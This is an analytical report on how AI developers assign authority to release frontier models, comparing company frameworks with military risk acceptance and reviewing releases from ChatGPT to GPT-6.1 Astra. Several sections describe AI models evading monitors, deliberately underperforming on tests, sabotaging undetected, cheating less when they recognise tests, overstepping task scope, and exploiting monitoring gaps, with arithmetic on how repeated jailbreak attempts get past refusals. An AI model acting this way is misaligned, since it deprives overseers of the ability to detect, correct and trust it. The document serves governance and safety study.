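Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the two executives make "the ultimate determination" on whether the risk assessment is adequate and on the deployment or development plans that follow from it. They do this when they approve a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months rather than with each new model. Between reports, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for approving relevant development and deployment decisions.

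Under version 2.2, directors and trustees heard about a deployment before it went ahead and could object. The policy now guarantees them the Risk Report and the decision only after the executives have given their approval. The regular briefings added in April may give them earlier warning, but Anthropic does not tie these briefings to individual releases.

Requiring two people helps because either can refuse, and because an investigator would have only two people to question rather than a committee. However, the policy has no procedure for resolving a disagreement between them, and it does not name either person. The chief executive is easy to identify, but a reader has to find the Responsible Scaling Officer's name in another source, such as Anthropic's October 2024 announcement that its co-founder Jared Kaplan was taking the post.

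The same officer who approves releases also interprets the policy, oversees its resources and receives reports that the company has broken it. Anthropic partly makes up for this. Staff can report to another executive instead, complaints about the officer can go to a board member, and an outside firm checks about once a year whether the company followed its main procedures. That check covers only procedure, so it would not show whether a particular release was a mistake.

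### When the board and the trust must agree

The special case concerns what Anthropic calls marginal risk. The company may conclude that AI systems like its own pose a high risk to the world, but that its own model adds little because competitors' models create much of the same danger anyway. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the Risk Report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects directors of Anthropic. This is the only case in which the trust can veto the executives' decision.

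This rule is Anthropic's closest equivalent to the military practice of sending more serious decisions to more senior people, but it depends on the type of argument rather than the level of risk. Executives can approve a dangerous model themselves if they believe its benefits justify its risks, but they need approval from the board and the trust if they rely on what competitors are doing, even for a less dangerous model. This makes some sense because any company can easily make the argument about competitors, but it would be reasonable to require the same approval whenever the remaining risk is high.

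Someone also has to judge whether the argument played a "major role", and under the policy the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets its terms. The officer could therefore help decide whether their own decision needs approval, and might be tempted to conclude that it doesn't. Program managers face a similar temptation when they rate hazards. Anthropic's board could remove the officer's temptation by judging the argument's role itself.

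OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must acknowledge the change publicly, avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These conditions are stricter in substance than Anthropic's, but OpenAI does not require its board to approve the change.

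Outside the special case, the trust can do more to inform people and expose problems than to stop a release. It can request an outside review of a Risk Report, whether public or private. Anthropic must also arrange a review if the report covers models that could dramatically speed up AI research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. Their criticism is therefore likely to arrive after the executives have approved the report, although Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider the report.

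The trust also speaks publicly, in a commentary at the end of Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026). Its strongest power, electing directors, is indirect. A board can replace a chief executive, but this would take far too long to prevent a release planned for next week. The trust cannot block changes to the policy either. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

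### The argument over version 3

The most disputed change in version 3 concerned the limits on the decision-makers. Under version 2.2, Anthropic had to restrict deployment and further training if it could not show that it had met the required safeguards, whatever its competitors did. In version 3, the company separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations if its competitors don't.

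Anthropic explains its reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the first edition of version 3. It argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If a careful company stopped while others carried on, Anthropic says, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. Anthropic says this situation had not yet arisen but seemed likely enough to prepare for. It thinks the best solution would be for outside bodies to judge every leading developer's safety arguments. Anthropic (2026) also presents the rewrite as a way to make the company's decisions more transparent and accountable.

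It was also hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a rule that stops a company at a threshold is less useful if nobody can tell. Two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed one of its thresholds for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgment than it would like.

Critics can accept most of this and still object that Anthropic withdrew the old commitment before it was tested. The commitment mattered because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told TIME in February 2026 that without firm thresholds the danger could rise gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry closely, credits the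 company with an unusual governance structure and a relatively strong safety culture, but considers that culture still inadequate.

The old policy was also less binding than it looked. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether the company had met the requirements, and because the policy was voluntary, the company could loosen them. In May 2025, for example, it decided that one of its security standards no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, arguing that the change fitted the threats it was trying to prevent.

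The company's case is strongest when a rival is about to release something more dangerous. It does not justify letting two executives accept a high risk alone when competition plays no major part in their reasoning, or telling the board and the trust about a decision after approval instead of before. Anthropic could go back to notifying them before approval without giving up any of its freedom to respond to competitors.

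Version 3 retains some conditional promises. If Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It will also delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and it has not matched them. Both conditions require strong evidence about other companies, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack enough information to know whether a condition applies.

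### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as published in 2025, names governance bodies rather than officeholders. It requires an appropriate governance body to find the safety case adequate before general release of a model that has reached one of the framework's critical capability levels. The framework lists the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council, and the Google Trust & Compliance Council as examples of bodies that may review the company's response to such a model.

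The councils listed are only examples, so the company can choose the body case by case, and an outsider cannot tell which one has the last word if two disagree. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk and grades companies on safety, found that decision authority at Google DeepMind was unclear. The institute is not neutral, since it wants much tighter limits on AI development, but the framework's wording supports this finding.

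Google DeepMind may well have precise internal rules, and a council can bring in more expertise than one executive has. But if a council approves a model that causes harm, each member can say they relied on the others. The company could keep its councils and still name the executive who signs off on a release after hearing them.

### Meta, xAI and Microsoft

After OpenAI, Microsoft is the clearest about who decides. Under its Frontier Governance Framework of February 2025 (a different document from OpenAI's of the same name), the executive officers responsible for its AI governance program, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment. They receive a recommendation that must include, among other things, a case that the model's benefits outweigh the residual risk. Because there are several officers and they can delegate, it is hard to trace a decision to one person, but the authority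 to accept the risk clearly lies with the officers.

In its 2025 Frontier AI Framework, Meta gives the release decision to a leadership team, which can ask for more testing, require more safeguards or approve the release. The framework does not identify the team's members.

In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI said it intended to give each major area of risk, such as cyberattacks, a "risk owner" responsible for reducing it. This is a good idea because somebody would have to keep working on a known danger. But a duty to reduce a risk does not include the authority to refuse a release, and a risk owner without that authority could be blamed for someone else's decision.

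### The decision rights side by side

None of these companies names an individual in the rule that assigns the decision. The table's final column therefore shows whether the rule identifies a particular office, from which an outsider could find the person. The table covers written powers over releases and excludes a board's general power to dismiss an executive.

| Company and date of rules | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule or stop | Who must be told | Does the rule lead to a person? |
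|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025, with the agreements of October 2025 | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or a delegate | Safety and Security Committee can halt; the board can reverse | The committee can see the process and demand reports, but no fixed notice for each release | Yes, unless the chief executive delegates |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Internal experts, who draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board and trust, each of which must approve if marginal risk plays a major role | Board and trust, promptly after approval of a Risk Report | Yes, to two people |
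| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Not specified | An appropriate governance body | Not specified | Not specified within the company | No |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | Staff, who submit the case for deployment | Executive officers for AI governance or their delegates | Not specified | Not specified | Partly, to a small group |
| Meta, 2025 | Research, product and review teams | A leadership team | Not specified | Not specified | No |
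| xAI, August 2025 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No, only to planned risk owners |

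## What the person deciding on a model is shown

An official who signs to accept a weapon's hazard sees its severity, its probability and the resulting risk level. Executives who decide on a frontier model mostly see descriptions of what the model can do and arguments that it is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic have published enough about these documents to show how much their conclusions depend on judgment.

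### OpenAI's acceptance determination

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI describes a step it calls "systemic risk acceptance determination". Systemic risks are foreseeable risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Staff place the model in a tier for each kind of danger:

| Tier | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical weapons | Loss of control |
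|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives help comparable to public sources, or technical help with known methods | Adds little to what a search engine offers, or gives experts minor help | Completes complex tasks below expert level, and deceives only when testers prompt it heavily |
| 2 | Removes bottlenecks that limit small groups of attackers | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | Roughly matches an expert on long tasks, and can reliably evade many kinds of detection |
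| 3 | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat | Outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and can hide from monitors that it is evading control |

A low score on some tests can rule out that a model has reached a higher tier, but a high score does not prove that it has. Staff therefore also consider outside evaluations, experts' attempts to misuse the model and other evidence before making a "holistic judgment". As models improve, fewer will get low scores, and more decisions will depend on that judgment.

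OpenAI also applies safety margins. It treats the abilities that testers draw out of a model as a minimum, because users may later find better tools or techniques. When it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, it has sometimes assumed that the model had. These precautions are sensible, but neither margin is quantified, unlike that of a bridge designed for twice its expected load. An executive who hears that a model is "treated as Tier 2" therefore does not know how much error that classification can tolerate.

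A tier describes a model's ability, which is different from its residual risk. A Tier 3 model that only a few vetted researchers can use may be less dangerous than a Tier 2 model open to everyone. To judge the residual risk, staff consider the scale and probability of harm and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI does not deploy a model if the residual risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but the framework doesn't define those levels or match them to tiers.

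For models covered by EU law, OpenAI gives three examples of events that could undermine its written justification for accepting a risk: further training that changes the model's abilities, new uses or connections that increase the risk, and a serious incident. After such an event, OpenAI reassesses the risk and updates its report on the model as appropriate. It also considers every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. But the framework does not make the original acceptance lapse during a reassessment, so a model can presumably stay in use while OpenAI has reason to doubt the justification.

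### Anthropic's chain of claims

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covers the period to 15 July. The 186-page report assesses three dangers: misalignment, AI that automates research, and biological and chemical weapons. The main models it assesses are Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic does not plan to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

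The misalignment section has the most formal argument. Anthropic is concerned here with a model that deliberately misuses its access, for example by sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It divides misalignment into forms it already knows about, unknown forms that appear in many situations, and unknown forms that appear only in particular ones. The total risk is the sum, over these three groups, of

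probability that the misalignment exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this equation as true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms. Anthropic mostly fills them in with words, through eight claims:

| Claim | Anthropic's wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Models have strong abilities to deceive or evade oversight | "Unlikely" | Much of the evidence comes from tests, which such a model might recognise |
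| 2. Expected harm from known misalignment | "Low" | Covers only catastrophic harm |
| 3. Severe unknown misalignment exists across many situations | "Very unlikely" | Two of its four supporting claims reach only "somewhat unlikely" |
| 4. Expected harm from severe unknown misalignment in particular situations | "Low" | Rests largely on past experience, and Anthropic is less confident of it than of claim 3 |
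| 5. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from known or situation-specific misalignment | "Likely" | Depends on monitoring that has gaps |
| 6. Safeguards would prevent catastrophe from unknown, widespread misalignment | "Somewhat likely" | Nobody has detected the problem that the safeguards must stop |
| 7. The list of eight routes to catastrophe is good enough | "Sufficient" | A capable model might find a ninth |
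| 8. Risk from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose | "Low" | Relies partly on guesses about people's motives |

Most of the argument depends on claim 1. If a model can hide its intentions, its good behaviour in tests and monitored work is much weaker evidence, and Anthropic accepts that many of the other claims would then fail. Some of the evidence for claim 1 comes from the reasoning that models write before they answer. But during training, a fault exposed this reasoning to grading in 2.7 per cent of episodes for Mythos 5 and 5.1 per cent for the earlier Mythos Preview. Grading a model's reasoning can teach it to write reasoning that scores well. Anthropic believes the fault made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

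Claim 5 relies on a model probably needing several attempts to cause a catastrophe, and on monitors probably catching at least one of them. Suppose a monitor checks a random quarter of the model's actions and recognises every attempt it checks. It would have a 94 per cent chance (1 − 0.75^10) of catching at least one of ten attempts. If the model made all ten where there was no monitoring, the chance would be zero. Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in the company's monitoring. Anthropic also did not notice that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during evaluations, until events at OpenAI prompted a review. Mowshowitz reasonably asks whether the company would notice something subtler.

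### The overall rating and its limits

Anthropic rates the overall risk of misalignment as "low", up from "very low" in February, citing recent cybersecurity incidents and greater uncertainty. It maintains that its arguments probably still support "very low". Mowshowitz points out that they can't, because Anthropic rates one part of the risk as "low" in claim 8, and a total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. He is inclined to call the risk "medium". Anthropic does not strictly define these terms, so it is hard to say which rating is right.

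Anthropic lists four limitations:

- Models may be better at hiding things than it believes.
- Abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.
- Models may recognise tests more often than it believes.
- Misalignment in particular situations may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

The report is unusually frank about these limitations, each of which undermines at least one of the eight claims. An executive who reads them still has to guess how much they should change the rating. The report also includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, that raises the concern that the company's training may improve the results of its alignment tests more than the alignment itself. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing this criticism, but a model's assessment of its own safety is weak evidence.

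### METR's questions

METR has reviewed two parts of the report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Mowshowitz summarizes it as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low. Reviewers can do both if they have their own reasons to believe a conclusion that they don't think the company has established. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback and kept all its conclusions.

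The disagreement over automated research is about whether Anthropic's models have crossed a specific threshold. Anthropic treats a doubling in the pace of AI progress, if automation causes it, as an early warning of much faster acceleration. It concluded that its models had not reached this threshold, and rated the risk as low, though with less confidence than before. Part of its evidence was a test of how often a model can diagnose research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8 per cent, and Anthropic thinks 85 per cent would indicate a model that could fully replace its research staff. METR examined extensive non-public data and agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

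METR had raised a similar problem with the February report. Anthropic answered more than two dozen of its questions, but METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* still found the company's conclusion inadequately supported, because it relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. By August the evidence was broader, but outsiders can see little of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. An executive who saw only the company's interpretation would therefore have missed important alternatives. METR published its view of the threshold on 5 November, almost four months after the date the report describes.

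### What a safety case would add

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that safety cases like the Nimrod's come from safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or release. Anthropic's misalignment section already looks much like a safety case, with a main conclusion, supporting claims, evidence and limitations.

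A complete safety case would also set the acceptable level of risk before anyone assessed the model. It would cover a particular model in a particular use, whereas the Risk Report covers several models. It would state what evidence would undermine each claim and what the company would do if that evidence appeared. For example, Anthropic writes that stronger protection against a model hiding malicious code for its successors to use should be possible, and that it would pay for it "if required". Mowshowitz wants to know when it would be required, because an answer would give others a condition they could check.

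Companies are moving in this direction slowly, and OpenAI still has only early guidelines. The reason is partly scientific. An aircraft engineer can calculate when a metal part will crack, but nobody can yet show that a model has no hidden abilities. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes a notable lack of stable scientific consensus and notes that most AI risk standards predate frontier models. A company that demanded a complete argument today might never release another model, or might start accepting weak arguments as complete. The Nimrod's safety case shows how dangerous accepting weak arguments can be. Calling the safety case an aim is therefore honest, but also convenient for a company that wants to keep releasing models.

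### Trying the military table on a model

The US military's risk table could in principle fill the gap, but it has trouble with models in five ways.

The military's top severity category, Catastrophic, starts at one death or $10 million of damage. OpenAI's systemic risks start at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion, so all of them would be Catastrophic on the military's table, and a bad industrial accident would get the same rating as a pandemic.

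**Shared faults.** If 10,000 separate items each have a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident and fail independently, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1 per cent, and the chance of two or more is about 1 in 20,000. Now suppose there are 10,000 copies of one model, with a one-in-a-million chance that the model contains a fault that makes every copy fail under the same conditions. The expected number of accidents is 0.01 in both cases, and the table gives each copy the same rating as each separate item, but a failure of the model could cause 10,000 accidents at once.

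Weapons can share faults too, as the Osprey's gears did, but a fleet usually contains parts from different batches, while every copy of a model has the same weights. The systems around a model can also fail everywhere at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how one wrong label, which marked the chats as internal use, disabled the filters for all 133 million between May 2025 and April 2026. If the filters had failed independently in one chat out of a thousand, 133,000 chats would have gone unfiltered.

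Shared faults also make backups less useful. If two checks each miss one attack in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss one in a million. If a tenth of their misses have a common cause, both will miss about one in 10,000, a hundred times as many. Anthropic uses some Claude models to monitor other Claude models, so it has good reason to look for faults they share.

**Units.** As with the drone, the risk level depends on the unit used to measure how often failures occur, but the scale is larger. A dangerous failure in one of every ten million conversations would be rated only a Medium risk, even if a popular model produced ten such failures a day. A company would have to choose the unit before it saw the results.

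Attackers deliberately look for ways past a model's safeguards, whereas a motor jams without anyone trying to make it jam. If each attempt has a 1-in-10,000 chance of success, somebody who automates 10,000 different attempts has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through. The attacker can then publish the method, and the 1-in-10,000 rating no longer holds, because everyone else's chance of success rises to nearly one until the company repairs the flaw.

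**Recognised tests.** Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to seek high scores by any means. It cheated significantly less often when researchers told it that they were testing for cheating, and it often wrote that it was holding back because the test called for that. Suppose a model passes 3,000 safety tests but recognises 90 per cent of them as tests. Only the other 300 are good evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100, which raises the risk level of a potentially fatal fault from Serious to High. In practice, nobody knows what share of the tests a model recognises, so the correct bound is also unknown.

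The biological section of Anthropic's report contains real figures that can go into the table. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given well-resourced group tries to develop a weapon much worse than Covid-19 at 1 to 10 per cent, and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1 to 10 per cent. It puts the chance that somebody then uses the weapon or releases it by accident at 5 to 20 per cent per decade. Multiplying these ranges gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which would fit about ten such groups.

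At the high end of that range, the probability is rated Probable and the risk High, while at the low end they are rated Remote and Serious. In a US weapons program, the choice between two defensible estimates would therefore decide whether a military service's top acquisition official or someone one level below had to sign.

### What would still transfer

Common severity levels would be the easiest part of the military system to apply to AI. Companies could share definitions, as the military does, and extend the scale upward, with one level starting at OpenAI's threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion and another for harm on the scale of a pandemic. This would make their decisions easier to compare, even if the companies disagreed about every probability.

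The rule for unfinished software checks, which sends a decision to a higher level when evidence is missing, is even more valuable. OpenAI applies part of this rule: when it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it assumes the model has. That assumption can lead to stronger safeguards, but it doesn't change who accepts the remaining risk. Under the full rule, METR's doubt about the research threshold would have been enough to send the decision from Anthropic's two executives to its board. The board might well have agreed with the executives, but it would have had to read METR's reasons first.

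Evidence about frontier models is nearly always weak in some respect, so under this rule the board would have to approve almost everything and would soon start doing so quickly. The company would need to limit the rule to the most severe harms and to gaps in the evidence that could change the decision, such as an outside evaluator's disagreement about a threshold.

### Words or numbers

There are good reasons to state the risk in words rather than as a number. No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so there is no data on how often they do, and a figure such as 0.3 per cent would be an opinion that looks like a measurement. People also remember a number and forget its caveats, and a manager who knows that the limit is 1 per cent has a reason to estimate 0.9. On automated research, Anthropic reports that its staff could not agree on a likelihood, and an invented average would have hidden that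 disagreement.

A verbal risk rating can cover a wide range of probabilities. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview called it "very low, but higher than for previous models". Risk can rise a good deal and still be "very low", so a reader cannot tell whether it doubled or grew tenfold. The imprecision matters more when a conclusion depends on several steps. If it needs four and each is "likely", the conclusion holds 41 per cent of the time if "likely" means 80 per cent, and 81 per cent of the time if it means 95 per cent.

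On balance, the decision-maker should see ranges as well as words. Anthropic's biological estimates span a factor of 400, and an executive can see from that width how little anyone knows. Mowshowitz thinks several of the figures are too low, and he can say which ones and why, which would be much harder if the estimate were only "somewhat unlikely". With ranges, someone could also check years later whether the events a company called very unlikely had been rare. Each person who makes an estimate should write down their own range before the group discusses them, and the executive should see every range with the name of the person who gave it.

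## Model releases from 2022 to 2026: who decided and who could have stopped them

AI companies are more willing to link a named person to a decision to hold back a model than to a decision to release one. OpenAI's head of safety systems explained why the company shelved a model in September 2026, and Anthropic's chief executive announced his company's pause himself. When a company releases a model, it usually says only that "we" judged it safe enough.

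Much of what is known about OpenAI's early releases comes from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. The witnesses spoke under oath, but Musk's lawyers called some of them to support his claim that OpenAI had abandoned its charitable mission. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site, reported that three witnesses on one day suggested the company was failing that mission. Their testimony is good evidence of what they saw but weaker evidence of other people's motives.

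### ChatGPT and the GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, then on the board of the non-profit that controlled the company, testified at the trial that she learned of the release from screenshots on Twitter (Lopatto, 2026). She was not surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". She concluded that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was not motivated to help the board oversee the company.

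Managers may simply have thought there was nothing to report, because OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a research preview and built it on a model from a series that developers could already use. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were also directors, so part of the board presumably did know. But the executives still had to judge which of their own decisions the other directors needed to hear about. OpenAI had not yet published a safety framework, so outsiders had no rule to check that judgment against.

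OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review models, including GPT-4, before they reached users. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety researcher, testified that Microsoft deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to NeuronFeed's *musk lawsuit puts openai safety practices under legal scrutiny*. Campbell did not think the model posed a huge risk, but she wanted the company to "set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful", as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports. OpenAI's lawyers got her to agree that, in her speculative opinion, the company's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's own AI company, though this comparison has no bearing on whether anyone skipped a review.

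If Campbell's account is right, the joint board could review a model but could not physically keep it from users, because Microsoft already had a copy and a search engine to run it in. The accounts of her testimony do not identify who started the test in India. Under NASA's rule that cancelling a promised test counts as accepting a risk, whoever started the India test accepted the risk of using GPT-4 there, perhaps without realising it.

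### The removal and return of Sam Altman

The board's strongest power was to dismiss the chief executive, and it dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Toner testified that the reason was a "pattern of behavior", including problems with honesty and candor, rather than any single action. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered them jobs. OpenAI agreed within five days to take Altman back, and Toner resigned from the board.

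The board had clear legal authority but could not make its decision last. The company could not operate without a few hundred specialists, which gave the staff an informal veto over the directors. Dismissal was therefore a poor way to control releases, and any later director considering it would know that it had failed.

The board may still have been able to stop a release. Employees who would resign over the loss of their chief executive might have accepted a three-week delay to a launch. The episode is a good argument for giving overseers a smaller power they can use often, such as postponing one model.

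Executives also had views about who should sit on the board that oversaw them. According to WIRED's *‘I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me,’* Brockman testified that he had supported removing Toner from the board, without specifying a reason. He had also supported removing another director, Adam D'Angelo, or keeping him out of some discussions, after D'Angelo's company Quora launched a chatbot that competed with ChatGPT. The objection to D'Angelo, who is still a director, was about an ordinary conflict of interest.

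### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its late safety report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and offered it free to users of its Gemini app within days. It published the model card, a summary of the model's design and safety testing, about three weeks after the release. Google explained the gap by calling the release experimental.

Google's "experiment" label would make no difference in a US weapon program, where somebody must accept a known risk before the first test crew is exposed to it. People who opened the app were exposed to the same model whether Google called it an experiment or a product. The label might have justified a smaller release, for instance to a few hundred volunteers who had read about the risks.

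Google may well have finished its safety tests before the launch and needed the extra weeks only to write them up, but readers cannot tell from a late report. It shows what the company knew in April. Tracing the decision requires knowing what the person who approved the release had read in March, and Google did not name that person.

### The Safety and Security Committee's two delays

Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, gave the best public evidence that someone outside the company's management has slowed a release. He testified on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay", and that its requests for information before a final review had held up a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, adds that Kolter reported no pushback from the company.

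The informal delays may matter more than the two formal ones. The committee can hold up a release by asking a question, without anyone having to record an objection. OpenAI expressly denies this power to its Safety Advisory Group, but the committee appears to have something close to it. The disadvantage is that such delays leave little record.

OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, when, for how long or why. The lack of pushback could mean that managers respect the committee, or that it asked for little. The testimony also predates GPT-6 Astra by almost four months, so it isn't evidence about that release. The delays may even predate the October 2025 agreements, in which case they don't show how the committee's current powers work.

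Kolter also described the staff who produce the evidence, about 200 people working on safety at OpenAI in teams for guardrails and evaluations, preparedness, alignment, model policy and investigations (Lopatto and Field, 2026). They offer a committee of part-time directors a lot of expertise. But they all work for the company the committee oversees, so their expertise helps only if they can tell the committee things their managers would prefer it not to hear.

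### GPT-6 Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September, the day it confirmed the model's Critical rating for cyberattacks, it declined to give reporters a specific date for the general release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. The general release came two days later.

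Astra's abilities were not in dispute. In one assessment it found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack. Opening a single file in the browser then let the model run commands on the host computer. The case for releasing such a model depended on its safeguards, for which OpenAI published this evidence:

| Safeguard | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses harmful requests | Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that tried to get around its refusals; its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 per cent | About one attempt in 12 got past this layer |
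| The model respects limits | Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in tests based on the Hugging Face incident; Sol tried to in 56 per cent | The tests copy a failure that OpenAI already knew about |
| Monitors check its reasoning and actions, and can stop it | OpenAI believes that the weaker safeguards it had earlier would have prevented the Hugging Face incident | Astra can sometimes evade monitors when told to |
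| Few people get its most advanced cyber abilities | Access starts with a small group of testers | Defenders outside the group also go without |

Astra's refusal rate of 0.915 in the first row can mislead, because an attacker can try more than once. If an attacker makes ten different attempts and each has the same independent chance of success, Astra refuses all ten with a probability of 0.915^10, or about 41 per cent, which leaves a 59 per cent chance that at least one gets past the model. Astra is still a real improvement on Sol, for which that chance would be over 99 per cent. Separate classifiers should catch many of the requests that the model accepts, but OpenAI's two announcements do not include a success rate for all the layers together, which an executive would need to judge the remaining risk.

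The hardest part of the decision, described in the third row, was that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, which OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed when the model was released. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and was less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected.

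OpenAI gave reasons not to be too alarmed by these results. Most came from tests in which the model was told to evade monitoring. The company found no sign that Astra hid messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol did.

The last of these is weaker than it looks, because flags would halve whether the model misbehaved half as often or misbehaved as often as before and hid half of it. Astra's clean record in the tests based on the Hugging Face incident supports the view that it misbehaved less. Still, OpenAI relied partly on monitors to show that the model behaved well, when it had just found that the model was better at evading them. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this on the day of the release, since few customers would have thought to ask.

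So somebody at OpenAI decided that better behaviour was worth a loss of visibility. Under the company's rules, the chief executive or a delegate decides after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group, which suggests that Altman made the decision. But neither announcement names him as the decision-maker, mentions a delegate, or reports what the group recommended. The closest thing to a risk acceptance is a sentence from 1 September: "we believe Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm for release". Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, and Fouad Matin, a researcher, spoke to reporters about the model that day, but this doesn't show that either of them made the decision.

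OpenAI also did not say in the announcements whether the Safety and Security Committee cleared Astra. The committee probably examined the model, since Kolter had described a final review as a normal step, and OpenAI said at the time that the committee was overseeing the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Astra was the first model to get a Critical rating, and if the committee did approve it, OpenAI could easily have said so.

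### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks later, OpenAI held back the next version. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorized behaviour. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports that the model did not stay within the scope of its tasks. The two problems are related, because a model that keeps trying when blocked may also try to get around permission checks.

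OpenAI's own researchers raised the concerns, so this is a documented case of a company listening when its staff objected to a release. It is less clear who decided. Jain may have had the authority to withhold the model, or may have advised Altman and then explained Altman's decision. OpenAI didn't publish the test results or the standard the model had to meet, so outsiders can't tell how far it fell short.

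The Wall Street Journal reported the delay first, and OpenAI's statement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump to discuss safety and other topics. A sceptic could see the timing as good publicity. More importantly, OpenAI might not have announced the decision without the newspaper's report. If companies disclose only some of their refusals, the public can't know how often they refuse to release a model.

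OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the refusal delayed customers' upgrade by only a few weeks. This weakens the argument that holding a model back always does a company too much harm, at least when its next version is nearly ready.

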